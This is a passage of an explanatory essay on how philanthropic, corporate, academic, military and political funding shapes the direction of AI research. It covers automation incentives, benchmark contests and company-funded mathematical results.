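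Governments have tended to concentrate on national security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Philanthropic donors have given more to research on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. This research has no customers and, until recently, had little government support. But one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and much of this agenda therefore reflects the judgement of a few people. Gebru and other critics argue that such donors neglect harms that AI is already causing.

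### Replacing workers or helping them

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that private incentives also favour AI that replaces workers over AI that makes them more useful. They divide production into tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour unless the savings are large enough to create jobs elsewhere. Technology can also create new tasks for people, as computers did for programmers. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, such as automated phone menus, which replace workers but barely raise productivity.

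Taxes are one reason companies might automate too much. Suppose a worker takes home $30 an hour, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $40. An untaxed machine does the same work for $35. The employer saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but society uses $35 of resources for work that a person would have done for $30. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at about 25%, and equipment and software at only about 5%.

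Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the funding mix, arguing that large technology companies see AI mainly as a way to remove people from processes and that governments no longer support enough research to offer an alternative. Inventors also can't fully capture the benefit of creating new tasks for workers, since much of the gain goes to workers and other employers.

Their historical evidence is consistent with this argument. They estimated that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next 30 years, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. These figures come from changes in labour's share of income in each industry, which also depends on trade and companies' market power. Most of the period also came before modern AI.

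David Autor and colleagues found in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940, which gives some grounds for optimism. The people who developed the technology behind those jobs often hadn't planned them. In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one person's task can create opportunities for others. Satellite navigation, for example, made London taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable but let many more people work as drivers.

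It is also hard to tell in advance whether AI research will help workers or replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by about 15% on average, and by much more for beginners. The employer could use that gain to answer more questions or to employ fewer people. The tax argument applies to any employer that buys the technology, whoever paid for the research. Acemoglu and Restrepo's case is therefore stronger as a criticism of tax policy than as evidence about research funding. Developers do have an incentive to build products that reduce employers' wage bills, though. Agility, for example, promotes its warehouse robot by comparing its price with the cost of a human worker.

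### Academic fashion

Researchers can narrow a field without pressure from companies. A scientist who works on a popular method can find collaborators, reviewers and jobs more easily, while the benefits of continuing work on a neglected method mostly go to others. Most university researchers neglected neural networks in this way until 2012.

Language models are the latest topic to become popular in AI research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had language models among their keywords. By 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, grew from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

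The study doesn't separate papers by funder, so it can't show whether academics were following companies, one another or the evidence. The timing suggests that companies influenced academics, since the surge began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But language models also worked much better than most alternatives, so it would have been a mistake for the field to ignore them.

### Military and political funders

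The US defence department changed the direction of AI research long before large technology companies could. DARPA's early grants were open-ended, and one researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called them "patient money". In the late 1980s the agency began to replace them with competitions in which teams tried to get the highest score on the same task, using data they had not seen before. These competitions were early versions of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers still use to compare models.

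The first contest, in 1987, was for speech recognition. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's system of hand-written rules, then won clearly the next year against more competitors. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that such contests helped AI researchers make rapid progress but led them to value accuracy above explanation, efficiency and theory. On this view, companies later took over a field that a government agency had already narrowed. However, several kinds of statistical method flourished under the same system in the 1990s and 2000s, so benchmarks alone can't explain why deep learning became so dominant. Technology companies' data and computing power probably mattered at least as much.

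Military funders also steer research by how they describe it. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 defence department documents inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. The department often mentioned war even in calls for basic research. In one, the army suggested that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the defence department, so its researchers have good reason to write proposals that fit these calls.

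Proposals can be a poor guide to the research. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that in the 1970s DARPA's staff found his group's attempts at military justifications so bad that they wrote their own and attached them to the proposals, without the researchers ever seeing them. Widder and colleagues studied what the department asked for, not what scientists then did, so they can't show how far the calls changed anyone's work.

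Elected governments steer research too, most directly when political appointees choose which proposals to fund. Even a government that wanted to support neglected methods would find it difficult because, as Klinger and colleagues point out, officials know less than researchers about which ideas are promising and are tempted to back whatever looks most likely to help the economy soon.

### Company-funded mathematics

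In October 2026, AI companies produced major results in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science that they can't easily sell. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard.

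Another result that month was a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An Anthropic model produced the proof, and two computer scientists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplified and strengthened it. The method takes time proportional to n^1.9992 for a list of n numbers, where researchers had thought n^2 was essentially the limit. For a million numbers that would save about 1%, which the method's extra steps would probably cancel out, so no company would pay for this to speed up its software.

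These results don't fit the simple theory that companies fund only what they can sell. But the companies did have commercial reasons to pursue them. Computers can check mathematical proofs, which makes mathematics useful for training and testing models that reason. Famous results also attract customers and recruits. Once a company has built a model to write software, using it on a theorem costs little by comparison. Commercial incentives can therefore shape how a company develops a model without limiting what people discover with it.

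The companies published their proofs, so anyone can check them and build on the theorems. But Anthropic had not released the models behind its results, so mathematicians elsewhere need its permission to use those models on their own problems.
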